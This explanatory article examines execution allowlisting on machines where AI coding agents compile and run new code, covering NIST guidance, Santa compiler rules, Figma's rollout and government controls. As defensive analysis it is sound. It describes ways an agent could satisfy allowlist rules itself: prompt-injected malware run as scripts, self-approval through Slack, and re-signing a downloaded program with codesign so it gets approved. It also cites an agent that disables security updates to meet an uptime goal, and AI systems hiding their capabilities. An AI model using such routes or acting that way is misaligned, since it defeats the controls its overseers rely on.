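# Execution allowlisting for AI agents that write and run new code

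## What execution allowlisting does, and why agents that write code strain it

Execution allowlisting is a security measure that lets a computer run only software that someone has approved in advance. The computer blocks any program that is not on the list of approved software, called the execution allowlist. Vendors and administrators also call the practice application control or binary authorization, and older documents call it application whitelisting. It is mainly used to stop malware from running, such as a malicious program that arrives as an email attachment.

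Execution allowlisting suits machines whose software changes slowly. A coding agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to edit files, run commands and act on the results with little or no human input, continually adds new software to the machine it works on. Much of what it runs is software it compiled seconds earlier, which an administrator could not have put on the allowlist in advance.

### What happens when a program starts

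A program starts when a person double-clicks its icon or another running program asks the operating system to launch it. The operating system finds the program's file on disk and prepares to load it into memory. On an ordinary machine, it then loads the file if the user has permission to execute it.

An allowlisted machine adds a step before the new program's first instruction runs. Enforcement software, either built into the operating system or hooked into it, examines the file. It checks the file's location and who signed it, and it may compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents that changes if the contents change at all. Then it looks for a matching rule. If a rule approves the file, the program loads without the user noticing the check. Otherwise, the load fails with an error message.

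That last case separates an allowlist from a denylist, the approach traditional antivirus software uses. A denylist blocks known bad programs and lets everything else run, so a file nobody has seen before runs under a denylist but not under an allowlist. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), the standard guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates allowlisting as potentially much more effective than antivirus against unknown malware. It argues that attackers increasingly tailor malware to a single target, so a denylist has no entry that matches it. An allowlist also blocks harmless new programs, because the enforcement software checks only whether a rule covers a file, not what the file would do.

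Most products can soften this default. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend trying out a list in audit mode, which lets everything run and logs what would have been blocked, before enforcing it. When enforcing the list, a product can either block every unlisted file or prompt a user or administrator to decide on each one. Nearly all products cover executable programs, and many cover at least some other files that a computer can run or load as code, such as libraries and scripts. Most check only files in storage, so they don't detect an attacker altering a program in memory after it has loaded.

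### What a rule can match

Each allowlist rule identifies software by some attribute, and the choice of attribute determines how safe the list is and how much work it takes to maintain. The NIST guide covers five attributes.

The loosest kind of rule approves everything in a given folder by its file path, so the administrator doesn't have to list each file or update the list at every patch. Sedgewick and colleagues call a path rule very weak on its own, because any malicious file that lands in the folder can run too. Its protection depends on who can write to the folder, so it is stronger when strict access controls limit writing to authorized administrators.

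The guide rules out using the filename alone. An attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one, and a file keeps its name when malware infects it. File size is only slightly better, because attackers can craft a file to match the original's length. Products typically combine size with other attributes, and the guide recommends using a signature or hash instead where feasible.

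A code signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since. An allowlist can approve everything that carries a publisher's signature, so it needs updating only when a new publisher appears or an existing one changes its key. But this approves all of a publisher's signed products, including old versions with known security holes. The guide also observed in 2015 that many publishers did not sign their files. An organization can issue its own signing key for software written in-house.

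A hash is the most exact way to identify a file. A hash rule matches only that file, whatever its name or location. But every patch produces a different hash. Legitimate software will fail to start if an administrator is slow to add the new hashes, and vulnerable versions will stay approved if the administrator never removes the old ones. For patches, the guide suggests confirming through the signature that the update is genuine, then adding its hash to the list. According to the guide, using signatures and hashes together is generally the most accurate basis for a list, but the upkeep can be a significant burden.

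### Software has to exist before anyone can list it

Allowlisting assumes that software is known before it runs. Sedgewick and colleagues give two main methods for building the list, and both start from files that already exist. An organization can get descriptions of known good applications from vendors and add its own for in-house programs. Or it can scan a clean machine that no end user has ever used and treat what it finds there as the approved baseline.

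Patches already disrupt this order of events. A machine that installs updates automatically may receive a new version before the list includes it, and the enforcement software then blocks the patched program as unknown. Some products let an administrator name a trusted updater, such as the organization's patch management software, and automatically add any files it writes to the list. Some also approve whatever a trusted compiler writes. Others consult a reputation service, which estimates from outside data whether a file or its publisher is trustworthy. These workarounds make approval depend on the updater, compiler or reputation service instead of on the file itself, so the list is only as reliable as they are.

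The guide's advice on where to use allowlisting follows from the same assumption. Sedgewick and colleagues write that it is more practical on machines that an organization manages centrally and that have "a consistent application workload". Their examples of easy cases are a kiosk allowed to run only a web browser and some security software, and a laptop that comes with all its authorized applications installed and whose user lacks the privileges to add more. They strongly recommend allowlisting for high-risk machines where security matters more than flexibility. They want organizations to do a risk assessment before using it on ordinary office machines, and to have staff dedicated to maintaining the list. They consider it generally infeasible for unmanaged home and small-office computers.

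A software developer's computer may well be centrally managed, but its workload is very inconsistent because the developer's job is to produce new programs.

### An hour of a coding agent's work

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program that reads dates from invoices. The model edits a function in the source code and issues a command to compile the program. The command goes through the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and applies permission rules. The compiler, part of the toolchain that turns source code into running software, writes a new executable file to disk. The agent runs that file against some test invoices. One test fails, and the harness returns the error text to the model, which edits the function and compiles the program again.

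Programmers have always worked in this loop. Each pass produces a local build, meaning one the agent builds and runs on the same machine, and most of these builds are useless within minutes.

If an agent compiles successfully 40 times in an hour, or once every 90 seconds, and each build follows a change that reaches the finished file, it produces 40 different executables with 40 different hashes. Nobody could have listed these hashes in advance, because each depends on every byte of a file that doesn't exist until the compiler has run. An administrator could approve each build as it appears, but at three minutes per file, the 40 approvals would take two hours. By then the agent would have produced 80 builds, and half would still be waiting for approval. Of the first 40 entries on the list, 39 would be for discarded versions, some containing bugs the agent was meant to fix. Those versions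 would stay approved until someone removed them.

The other attributes fare differently:

| The rule matches | What happens to the 40 builds | What else could run |
|---|---|---|
| The path of the build folder | All of them run | Anything that anyone, including the agent, writes to that folder |
| The filename | All of them run if the name stays the same | Any file with that name |
| The file size | A build runs only if its size happens to match | Any file padded to the right length |
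| The publisher's signature | None run unless someone or something signs each build | Everything else with that publisher's signature |
| The hash | None run | Nothing |

The path and filename rules let the agent work because they depend on things it controls, namely what it writes into the build folder and what it names the files. If a hidden instruction in a document misled the agent into writing a malicious program there, the path rule would allow that program just as it allows the invoice reader. The hash rule doesn't depend on anything the agent controls, so it would block the malicious program, but it would also block the agent's legitimate new code. The protection a signature rule gives depends on who holds the signing key. If the agent can sign anything it writes, the signature rule protects no better than the path rule.

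### Developers had this problem first

These problems were visible without AI. Microsoft ran into them with Smart App Control, a Windows 11 feature that gives ordinary consumers something close to allowlisting, without an administrator or a handwritten list. According to Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions*, Windows gets a prediction about the app from a security service. It lets the app run if it is predicted to be safe and blocks it if it is predicted to be malicious. If the service cannot make a confident prediction, Windows checks for a valid signature and blocks the app if it finds none.

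Lawrence, who works on Defender security software at Microsoft, explains in *Smart App Control* (2026) that the check covers libraries and scripts as well as the program the user clicked on, so a publisher can't get around it by having a small signed installer unpack unsigned code.

The service has no history for a program that a developer compiled a minute ago, and usually nobody has signed it. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, Smart App Control blocks unsigned, unknown development builds when it is enforcing. Signing them with a homemade certificate doesn't help. As Lawrence explains, the signature must trace back to a certificate authority in Microsoft's trusted root program, and an authority that the user or the company's administrator has chosen to trust doesn't count.

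Microsoft's solution was to have Smart App Control switch itself off for such people. The feature starts in an evaluation mode, in which it observes how the owner uses the machine to determine whether it suits the device or will, in the words of Microsoft's documentation, "get in your way too often". For most people it then switches itself on. It switches itself off if it detects someone whose legitimate work it would keep interrupting, and the documentation lists developers as an example. Lawrence explains that the feature causes too much friction on developers' and companies' machines because they commonly handle code that is unsigned or that few members of the public use.

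The forum answer gives developers three options if the feature gets in their way: turn it off, develop on a separate or virtual machine where it isn't enforcing, or sign their builds with a trusted certificate. Turning it back on used to require resetting or reinstalling Windows. Lawrence reports that an April 2026 update removed that restriction, so a developer can now turn it off to work and back on afterwards. While it is off, though, the whole machine loses its protection, including against programs that arrive by email.

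Smart App Control is a consumer feature, so it has to avoid annoying people, and a company with dedicated staff could insist on something stricter. Still, Smart App Control's designers had a strong incentive to find a rule that would allow a developer's new builds and block new malware, but they gave users a way to turn the feature off instead.

### What agents add

The exemption for developers could be defended on the grounds that the developer had written the program, knew roughly what it did, and compiled it perhaps a few dozen times on a busy day. That defense is weaker for coding agents.

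Part of the change is the volume of code that AI now writes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that Google's share had risen from 25% in 2024 to 50% the previous fall and then to 75%. Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026) reported in June that the figure for production code at the AI company Anthropic was 80%. Both companies build AI models and are probably ahead of everyone else. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cited a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

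An allowlist has to deal with the number of programs run, which a share of code also doesn't measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closer in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They estimate that developers who took up the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, touched 3.9 times as many files and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes). Those developers published only 1.3 times as many releases, a gap the researchers attribute to human bottlenecks such as code review.

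Because of this gap, a production server that runs only finished releases has modestly more to allowlist, while the machine where the agent works has to handle everything produced before a release, which grows much faster. The study did not count the executables these developers compiled, so any estimate of that increase is a guess.

Agents can create new executables faster than a person can review them. According to Semafor, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai described engineers as now supervising teams of autonomous agents. If one engineer supervises ten agents, and each compiles at the rate of the invoice example, a new executable appears every nine seconds. Enforcement that asks a person about each unlisted file works only if the person can consider each request, and at that rate they will approve everything or switch the prompts off. A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach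 while it runs, at least does not need a person to make decisions that often.

The harder loss is that there may be no one who knows what a given file is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that humans remain involved even where parts of AI research are becoming automated, but people can be involved in the work without knowing the programs that ran along the way. The engineer who approves the fix to the invoice reader may read the final source code carefully. Quite possibly, nobody looked at any of the 39 earlier builds, which ran on the same machine with whatever access the agent had.

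## Taking stock of what a coding agent runs

Before writing rules for a coding agent's machine, an administrator needs to know what the agent runs on it. The easiest way to find out is to run the allowlist in audit mode and read the log. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, also puts audit mode before enforcement in *Windows Defender application control*, its guide to the allowlisting feature built into Windows.

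A standard log doesn't record enough to show what a coding agent ran. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that each entry include the file's name, the time and the username. If the agent works under the developer's own account, the username doesn't show which of them started the program. An entry for the Python interpreter looks the same whether Python was running a vendor's utility or a script the agent wrote ten seconds earlier. So for each program, the administrator also needs the full command line, the program that launched it, and the program that last wrote the file. The log should cover libraries too, because much downloaded code runs only when an approved program loads it.

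Researchers have built recorders that capture some of this on Linux using eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event occurs. *AgentSight* (2025) records an agent's requests to the operating system alongside its encrypted traffic with the model, so an investigator can compare what the agent did with what it was trying to do. *Agent-Warden* (2026) builds a graph of the links between processes and files, which could be used to trace an unknown executable back to the compiler that wrote it. Its design depends on the kernel and the privileged component that loads the recorder being trustworthy, so an agent with administrator rights could corrupt the record. There are few public counts of the programs that coding agents start, and each organization will probably have to make its own.

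Turning the finished log directly into an allowlist would approve any harmful program the agent happened to run during the audit, and it would not cover any of the builds the agent makes afterward. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Operating system hardening* (2026) says it is more secure to decide what to approve based on business requirements than to approve whatever is already on a machine.

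### Six classes of executed code

The administrator can sort the log by who wrote the code and whether anyone could have identified it before it ran.

| What starts | Who wrote the code | Could anyone have identified it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| An installed toolchain program, such as a compiler | A vendor or open-source project | Yes |
| An interpreter running a script the agent wrote | A vendor wrote the interpreter and the agent wrote the script | The interpreter yes, the script no |
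| A freshly compiled binary | The agent, usually on top of other people's code | No |
| A program from a downloaded package | The package's authors | Yes, if someone chose the exact version in advance |
| A package's install script | The package's authors | Yes, on the same condition, though it may run before anyone reads it |
| A one-line command | The agent | No |

An interpreter is a program that runs a script without first compiling it into a separate executable. A package manager downloads and installs packages, and an install script is code that it runs during installation. A one-line command is code that the agent passes to an interpreter or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). This code is never saved as a file, so a rule has nothing on disk to match.

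Sorting program launches by program name misclassifies some of them. The build tool Make is part of the toolchain, but it runs commands listed in a file inside the project. If the agent has edited that file, that launch belongs with the agent's scripts. The same applies to a test runner, because it runs code that somebody else supplies.

A harness often passes each command through a shell, so a raw log may contain two starts for every compilation, one for the shell and one for the compiler. It seems reasonable to count a shell that only launches one program as part of that program's start, and a shell that does anything more as a one-line command.

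### What could go wrong, and what a list could stop

An allowlist works best against tampering by an outsider. If someone breaks into the machine and replaces the compiler with an altered copy, the copy's hash doesn't match the approved one, so a hash rule blocks it. The rule fails only if the tampering happened before the administrator recorded the hash, because the approved hash is then that of the altered copy.

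A malicious package is also a file from outside, so an allowlist can block it if nobody has approved it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes attackers publishing malicious tools under legitimate or similar names. It also warns that agents that load new packages as they work increase their exposure to untrusted code. An allowlist won't block a malicious package if it automatically approves everything the package manager installs, or if a reviewer approves a bad version.

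Planted instructions are harder to handle. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a web page, document or email, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. The joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An allowlist would stop that malware from starting, but the attacker could instead have the agent write the same program as a script and run it through an approved interpreter.

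Sometimes the attacker needs no new code. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

For the same reason, an allowlist won't prevent most honest mistakes. An agent that misreads an ambiguous request and deletes the wrong folder will probably use the operating system's own delete command, which is on every allowlist.

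The remaining case is an agent that acts against its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. It meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose, using only ordinary administrative tools. They also report that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including hiding their true capabilities. An allowlist restrains such an agent only when the agent needs a program that isn't on the list and can't create an allowed substitute. A capable coding agent can often write a replacement for a blocked program.

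### Could the agent satisfy the rule itself?

One test for every allowlist rule is whether the agent itself could produce a file that satisfies it. The agent might do this by writing, renaming or signing a file, copying it into an approved folder, or getting an approved program to do any of these. An agent that can edit the allowlist can satisfy every rule on it.

Whether an agent can run code it has just written depends on the machine and the account as well as the allowlist rule. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes sample path rules for AppLocker, an older Windows allowlisting feature. They let everyone run anything in the main Windows folder, except in a few subfolders such as those for temporary files and scheduled tasks. Ordinary users can often write to subfolders of that kind, so the exceptions help stop people from running programs they put there themselves. An agent under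 an ordinary account could not write to the rest of the Windows folder, so it could not put new code where the rule would let it run. An agent under an administrator's account could do so with the same rule in place.

Rules that trust an installer or updater need the same check. On Linux, for example, the program fapolicyd can approve files that the system's package manager has installed and registered. This is sensible when only administrators can install software. But if the agent is allowed to run the package manager with administrator rights, it could package its own program and install it to get it approved.

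A rule that fails the test may still be worth having. For example, a path rule that approves the agent's build folder would still block a malicious attachment that the developer opens from the downloads folder, but it cannot restrain the agent or anyone who has gained control of it. A rule that passes also has limits, since an agent that cannot get any new file approved can still do damage with the programs already on the list.

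### Counting one session

Suppose programs start 400 times during an agent's session, and the allowlist covers the toolchain and the interpreters. One-line commands count as scripts here, and install scripts as packages.

| Class | Starts | Is the program that starts on the list? | Did someone other than the agent approve all the code that ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolchain | 250 | Yes | Yes |
| Interpreter running the agent's scripts | 90 | Yes | No |
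| New binaries | 40 | No | No |
| Packages | 20 | No | No |

In the first two rows, which total 340 of the 400 starts, or 85%, the program was on the list. A list that checks only program files would allow these 340 starts and block the other 60. In 90 of the 340, however, the approved program was an interpreter carrying out instructions that nobody except the agent had seen. That leaves 250 starts, or 62.5% of all 400, that ran only code approved by someone other than the agent.

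The gap widens as the administrator makes the list more convenient by approving code automatically. If a new rule approves everything the compiler writes, the 40 new binaries can run and the naive figure rises to 380 starts, or 95%. Another rule that approves whatever the package manager installs raises it to 100%. The stricter figure stays at 62.5% because nobody has reviewed any more code. If a person instead reviewed the packages behind the 20 package starts, the stricter figure would rise to 270 starts, or 67.5%.

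Even the stricter percentage can mislead, because it depends on how a project is built. If the build calls the compiler separately for each source file, the session might include another 250 toolchain starts. The stricter figure would then rise to 500 out of 650, or about 77%, with the same 150 unapproved starts. It is probably better to track the number of unapproved starts and try to reduce it, or to limit what those programs can reach, because one harmful start is enough to cause an incident and a percentage doesn't identify which start is harmful.

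### What government rules require

The main American catalog of controls is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53. Each control is a short requirement with blanks that the organization fills in. A minor release in August 2025 revised the requirements of only one existing control, SI-7(12), on checking the integrity of software that users install. The requirements of the four controls most relevant here did not change.

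NIST's CM-7(5) is the allowlisting control. It requires an organization to identify the software it authorizes, enforce a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy", and review the list at an interval it chooses. According to STIGViewer's *Authorized Software*, the control is in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. The accompanying discussion allows an organization to limit approved software to specific versions or a specific source, and it includes scripts and libraries among the levels at which to monitor. A company could perhaps name its own build service as the source. The text doesn't mention developers or programs that a machine compiles for itself.

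FedRAMP, the US program for approving cloud services, requires authorized software to be reviewed "at least quarterly or when there is a change", according to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*. If every local build counted as authorized software, the 40 new binaries in the session would require 40 reviews.

CM-7(7) is closer to an agent's situation. It covers binary or machine-executable code that comes from sources with limited or no warranty, or without its source code. Such code may run only in a confined physical or virtual environment and with the explicit approval of people or roles the organization names, so a sandbox alone doesn't satisfy the control.

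A compiled open-source program that the agent downloads seems to qualify, since NIST notes elsewhere in the catalog that open-source software carries no warranty. It is less clear whether the agent's own build qualifies, because its source code is available but it would be odd to say that a model's output comes with a warranty. The control also doesn't specify whether someone must approve each file, so an organization might approve a whole class of builds in advance. Its wording doesn't cover scripts, which account for 90 of the 150 unapproved starts.

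CM-14 requires an organization to block installation of the components it specifies unless it has verified a digital signature made with a certificate it approves. SI-7(15) requires cryptographic authentication of specified components before installation, and STIGViewer's *Code Authentication* places it in the high-impact baseline. Both controls apply at installation. An agent that compiles a program and runs it from its working folder has arguably installed nothing, so neither control would clearly stop it. Where the controls do apply, an agent that can use an approved signing key can get its own code past them.

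Australia's rules cover more of what an agent runs. Allowlisting is one of the eight security strategies in the country's Essential Eight, which has three maturity levels. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control* makes Level Two the minimum for government organizations that must follow the country's protective security policy. Level One already restricts scripts and libraries as well as executables on workstations, and it covers users' profile folders, where developers often keep their projects. Level Two extends these restrictions to the rest of the workstation and to internet-facing servers. It also requires central logs of allowed and blocked events, so an organization at that level should already have much of the data it needs to take stock of what its agents run.

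These rules have no exemption for developers. ISM-0846, a control in Australia's wider Information Security Manual but not in the Essential Eight, allows only local administrator accounts and emergency "break glass" accounts to disable, bypass or be exempt from allowlisting. The directorate updated it in June 2026. Giving a developer an administrator account to get around this control would be worse, because an agent using that account could switch the allowlist off. ISM-1491, in the same manual, bars unprivileged users from running PowerShell and the Windows Command Prompt. Most coding agents on Windows could do very little without them.

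The Australian Signals Directorate accepts path rules as long as only approved users can write to the approved folders. An organization could nominally comply by approving the build folder and naming the developer as an approved user. But everything the agent wrote there under the developer's account would then run, and the rule would fail the test. A reputation service like the one behind Smart App Control wouldn't easily solve the problem either, because the directorate does not count a cloud reputation check as allowlisting. Devicie, a company that helps organizations meet the Essential Eight, advises giving special consideration to developers who need more flexible rules.

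On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the most recent guidance, which deals directly with AI agents. In this joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. They warn that an incomplete or outdated list may let an agent use commands beyond its intended privileges. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and be unable to change their own privileges. Both restrictions help keep an allowlist out of the agent's control.

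But the agencies recommend a list of approved tools, so an agent can use a listed version of Python to run any script it writes. They address this risk mostly through their other advice, such as using sandboxes, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and giving agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

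## Trusting whatever an approved compiler produces

The most direct way to let a coding agent run its own builds is to automatically approve any program that an approved compiler produces. Security engineers call this transitive allowlisting. The idea predates coding agents, and one well-documented version is in Santa, an open-source allowlisting tool for Macs. Santa began at Google, which archived its copy in February 2025, according to *Application Control with Santa*. North Pole Security now maintains Santa.

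### How Santa checks a program

When a program tries to start, Santa compares it with five types of rule, from the narrowest to the broadest, and applies the first one that matches. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* gives the order:

| Rule type | What it matches | What one rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| CDHash | A hash of the program's signed code | One signed version of a program |
| Binary | A hash of the whole file | One exact file |
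| Signing ID | The name the developer gave the program when signing it, plus the developer's Team ID | One program in all its versions |
| Certificate | The certificate that signed the program | Everything signed with that certificate |
| Team ID | The 10-character identifier Apple issues to a developer or company | Everything that developer signs |

This order makes exceptions easy. An administrator can approve everything from a software company by its Team ID, then block its cloud-storage program by Signing ID. However, Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked, so if someone steals a certificate, the administrator has to change the rule by hand.

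If no rule matches, Santa checks the file's path against any patterns the administrator has blocked or approved. If no pattern matches either, the result depends on Santa's mode. Monitor mode lets the program run and Lockdown mode blocks it. Standalone mode holds the program until the user approves it with a fingerprint, a hardware security key or a password, and then adds a local rule for it.

A program an agent has just compiled usually matches no rule on the allowlist. Lockdown would block all 40 builds in the invoice example, and Standalone would interrupt the developer 40 times in an hour.

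### From the linker to a new rule

To avoid this, the administrator turns on transitive allowlisting and gives one of the build tools a compiler rule. Like an ordinary rule, it lets the tool run, but it also makes Santa approve the programs the tool writes.

Suppose the agent is fixing the invoice reader on a Mac. It runs the compiler, which translates the source code, and then a linker joins the compiled pieces into one executable. Santa has a compiler rule for the linker, so when the linker closes the new file, Santa checks whether the file is in Mach-O, the format macOS uses for programs. If it is, Santa adds a rule that approves the file's hash on that machine only. When the agent runs the program, Santa finds the new rule and lets the program start. The new rule expires after six months.

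The new rule lets the invoice reader run but doesn't make it a trusted compiler, so Santa wouldn't automatically approve another executable that the invoice reader wrote.

Each build adds a rule, so an agent that made 40 builds an hour for 40 hours a week would accumulate 41,600 rules in 26 weeks, most of them for files that no longer existed.

The compiler rule must apply to the last program that writes to the file. If a signing tool adds a signature after the linker has finished, the file's hash changes and the rule Santa made for the linker's version no longer matches. North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* explains how to find the last writer by running eslogger, a macOS tool that records system events, during a build and searching its output for the new file's name. Depending on how the project is set up, the last writer in Apple's Xcode development software is the linker (ld),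 the signing tool (codesign), or lipo, which combines versions of a program for different processors.

### Installers and updaters

Transitive allowlisting resembles the use of trusted updaters in NIST's guide, whose files go onto the allowlist automatically. Sedgewick and colleagues tell organizations to choose these updaters carefully, because an attacker who compromises one could then compromise the allowlist and the machines it protects. But they warn that leaving out a necessary updater will probably cause operational problems.

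*Trusted Updater*, from the allowlisting vendor Ivanti, recommends trusting the part of an antivirus product that downloads updates, but never the part that scans files. The scanner opens every file the user opens, and in Ivanti's product all of those files would inherit the scanner's approval. Ivanti compares this to turning application control off. It also warns that trusting a web browser as an updater "has the same effect as trusting the entire Internet".

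A compiler is more like a browser than a software updater. An updater mostly delivers files that a software company has prepared, but a compiler's output depends on whatever source code someone gives it.

Microsoft's equivalent, called managed installer, is narrower than Santa's compiler rule. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control* (2017) explains that an organization names the tools it trusts to distribute software, and Windows approves the applications those tools deploy. Microsoft's *Manage approved apps for Windows devices with App Control for Business policy* describes how this works with Intune, the company's device management service. Once an administrator turns the feature on, every application that Intune deploys gets a tag, and an allowlist policy can approve anything with that tag. Applications deployed earlier get no tag, and existing tags remain if the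 administrator turns the feature off.

The tag also records how the file was created. According to Microsoft's *Managed installer and ISG technical reference and troubleshooting guide*, a file that the installer wrote directly can run. If an application writes a file once installed, Windows marks that file as a "child of child" and blocks it unless another rule approves it. So if Intune deployed a compiler, Windows would run the compiler but block the programs it compiled.

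This protects the machine from whatever an installed application might write later, but it also blocks some legitimate software. In *Cursor Automatic Updater*, a bug report on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, an administrator says that Cursor couldn't update itself after being deployed through Intune. The updater put an unsigned installer in the user's temporary folder. Intune hadn't deployed that file, so it had no tag and the allowlist blocked it.

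### How Figma put Santa on every laptop

Figma, which makes design software, has run Santa in Lockdown mode on all its company laptops. Aaron Osborne described the rollout in a post that covers compiler rules for locally built programs, according to issue *#287* of the security newsletter tl;dr sec. sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* summarizes the post and gives its figures.

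Figma first ran Santa in Monitor mode and recorded the programs that no rule covered. It wrote Signing ID and Team ID rules for the most common ones, which covered most program starts. The remaining programs were signed software that had no rule yet, unsigned programs from package managers, and unsigned programs that employees had built on their own laptops.

Figma then turned on Lockdown in stages over about three months. The first 10% of users had run no unknown programs in the past month. The company expanded to 25%, 50% and 70% by adding people with fewer than 10 unknown programs, and from the 70% stage every new employee started in Lockdown. Engineers and data scientists made up the last 30%. At 98% of users, the company paused for a month to investigate the machines that still had more than 10 unknown programs.

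During Figma's rollout, anyone could use a Slack command to put their laptop back into Monitor mode while the security team investigated. Figma removed the command when the rollout reached 100%, and a laptop that isn't in Lockdown can no longer reach the company's internal systems.

The finished system has about 150 rules approving software across the company and about 50 blocking it. It also has about 50 path rules, which Figma wants to reduce, and only about 10 compiler rules. The largest group is about 80,000 hash rules for downloaded packages, which an automated job generates. The security team maintains about 200 package rules, each naming a package such as the text editor Vim, and every 30 minutes the job looks up the current hashes at the official source. North Pole Security has since added a similar feature to Workshop, its management product for Santa.

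A new laptop could take several minutes to download the 80,000 rules, and if the connection dropped partway, Santa might block Chrome or Slack on an employee's first day. Figma now stores the rules for its most important applications on the laptop itself.

When Santa blocks a program, a Slack app checks it for malware and, if it finds none, lets the user approve the program for that laptop only. Santa normally takes up to a minute to pick up a new rule, but Figma cut the delay to about three seconds. If the newly approved program later requests sensitive permissions, such as access to the whole disk, another system withdraws them until the security team has reviewed the program.

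Users resolve over 90% of blocks this way, and the median user has three personal rules. A user at the 95th percentile sees three or four blocks a week, which suggests that a company can run a strict allowlist on developers' laptops without greatly inconveniencing them. These figures measure inconvenience and don't show how many attacks Santa stopped.

The approval process alone could not handle a coding agent's builds. Without a compiler rule, the agent in the invoice example would cause four blocks in six minutes, as many as that user gets in a week. Self-service approval also assumes that a person presses the button. An agent that can operate the developer's Slack account might be able to press it too, and so approve its own programs. A prompt that requires a fingerprint or a touch on a security key is safer, because the agent can't supply either.

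### Python and Go

Two of Figma's problems are likely to affect coding agents too. One involved Anaconda, a Python distribution popular with data scientists. When Anaconda installs Python, it uses codesign to sign each of its program files on the user's own machine. These ad hoc signatures don't identify a developer, so Figma couldn't write a Team ID rule for the files. The files' hashes also differ on each machine, so a hash rule that works on one laptop fails on another.

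Figma changed its rule server so that it could give looser rules only to the groups that needed them. Applying a compiler rule or a broad path rule to every laptop would also have solved the problem, but it would have weakened security for the whole company. A company could likewise limit looser rules to the machines that run coding agents, so that accountants' laptops don't get the same exceptions.

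The other problem was with the Go programming language's "go run" command, which compiles a program and starts it immediately. Santa sometimes can't add a rule fast enough, so it blocks a program that it would have allowed a moment later. If a developer compiles the program with "go build" and then runs it separately, Santa has time to add the rule.

A person who has seen this error before will try again. An agent might mistake it for a fault in its own code and start changing things that already worked. Figma's scripts can avoid the problem by using "go build", and a team could tell its agent to do the same. A path rule for the folder where Go puts these temporary programs also removes the delay, but it has the usual weakness of path rules.

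### A program is only as trustworthy as its source

A compiler rule allows a program because of the compiler that produced it, but the program's behavior depends mostly on its source code. The same compiler will compile an invoice reader or a program that deletes the user's files, as long as the code is valid.

Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, worked out a way to reason about this in the 1970s. The Biba integrity model gives every file, program and user a level that represents how far others can rely on it. In one version of the model, a running program's level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it reads, and it cannot write to anything above its current level. For a compiler, this means:

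level of the output ≤ the lowest of (compiler, source code, libraries, build instructions)

Suppose the compiler and the system's libraries are at level 3, a downloaded package is at level 2, and the agent's source code is at level 1. The finished program can be no higher than level 1, but a rule that trusts whatever the compiler produces lets it run as though it were at level 3. A better compiler wouldn't raise the program's level, because the source code would still be at level 1. Someone would have to raise the level of the source, for example by having a person review it.

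The source code's level depends in turn on what the agent read before writing it. If the agent looked up an error message on a public web page, then under the model its code can have a level no higher than the page's, because the page could have contained planted instructions. Most agents read a lot of outside text, so much of what they compile would get the same level as the open internet. Ivanti's warning about browsers leads to the same conclusion.

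Before agents, the least trusted input usually came from the developer, whom the company had chosen to trust, although downloaded libraries could be less trusted. With an agent, the least trusted input may be a stranger's text, and the program can still run with the developer's access. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, notes in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let agents act with the developer's full permissions and without asking for approval.

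Applying the Biba model strictly would make a developer's machine nearly unusable. The compiler would drop to level 1 once it read the agent's code, and any program it compiled afterward would also be at level 1, even if a trusted colleague had written the source. A low level doesn't mean that a program is harmful, and most of what agents compile is probably fine.

A practical system therefore needs some step that can raise a file's level after a suitable check. Compiling a program doesn't establish whether the user would want it to run, so it isn't enough to raise the file's level. Compilers check whether code is well formed. They reject many faulty programs, and some languages' compilers rule out whole classes of memory errors, but a program that uploads the developer's passwords can pass all of these checks.

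### Getting an outside program approved

Even if the agent's own code is an acceptable risk, the compiler rule should still block finished programs from elsewhere. Whether it does depends on which tool the rule covers. North Pole Security warns that a compiler rule for codesign "could potentially allow any binary to be re-signed and executed".

Suppose planted instructions cause the agent to download a malicious program. The download tool has no compiler rule, so Santa adds no rule for the file and Lockdown blocks it. The agent then uses codesign to give the file an ad hoc signature, which requires no certificate from Apple. Because an approved tool has now written to the file, Santa adds a rule for its new hash. The malicious program then runs, although only its signature has changed.

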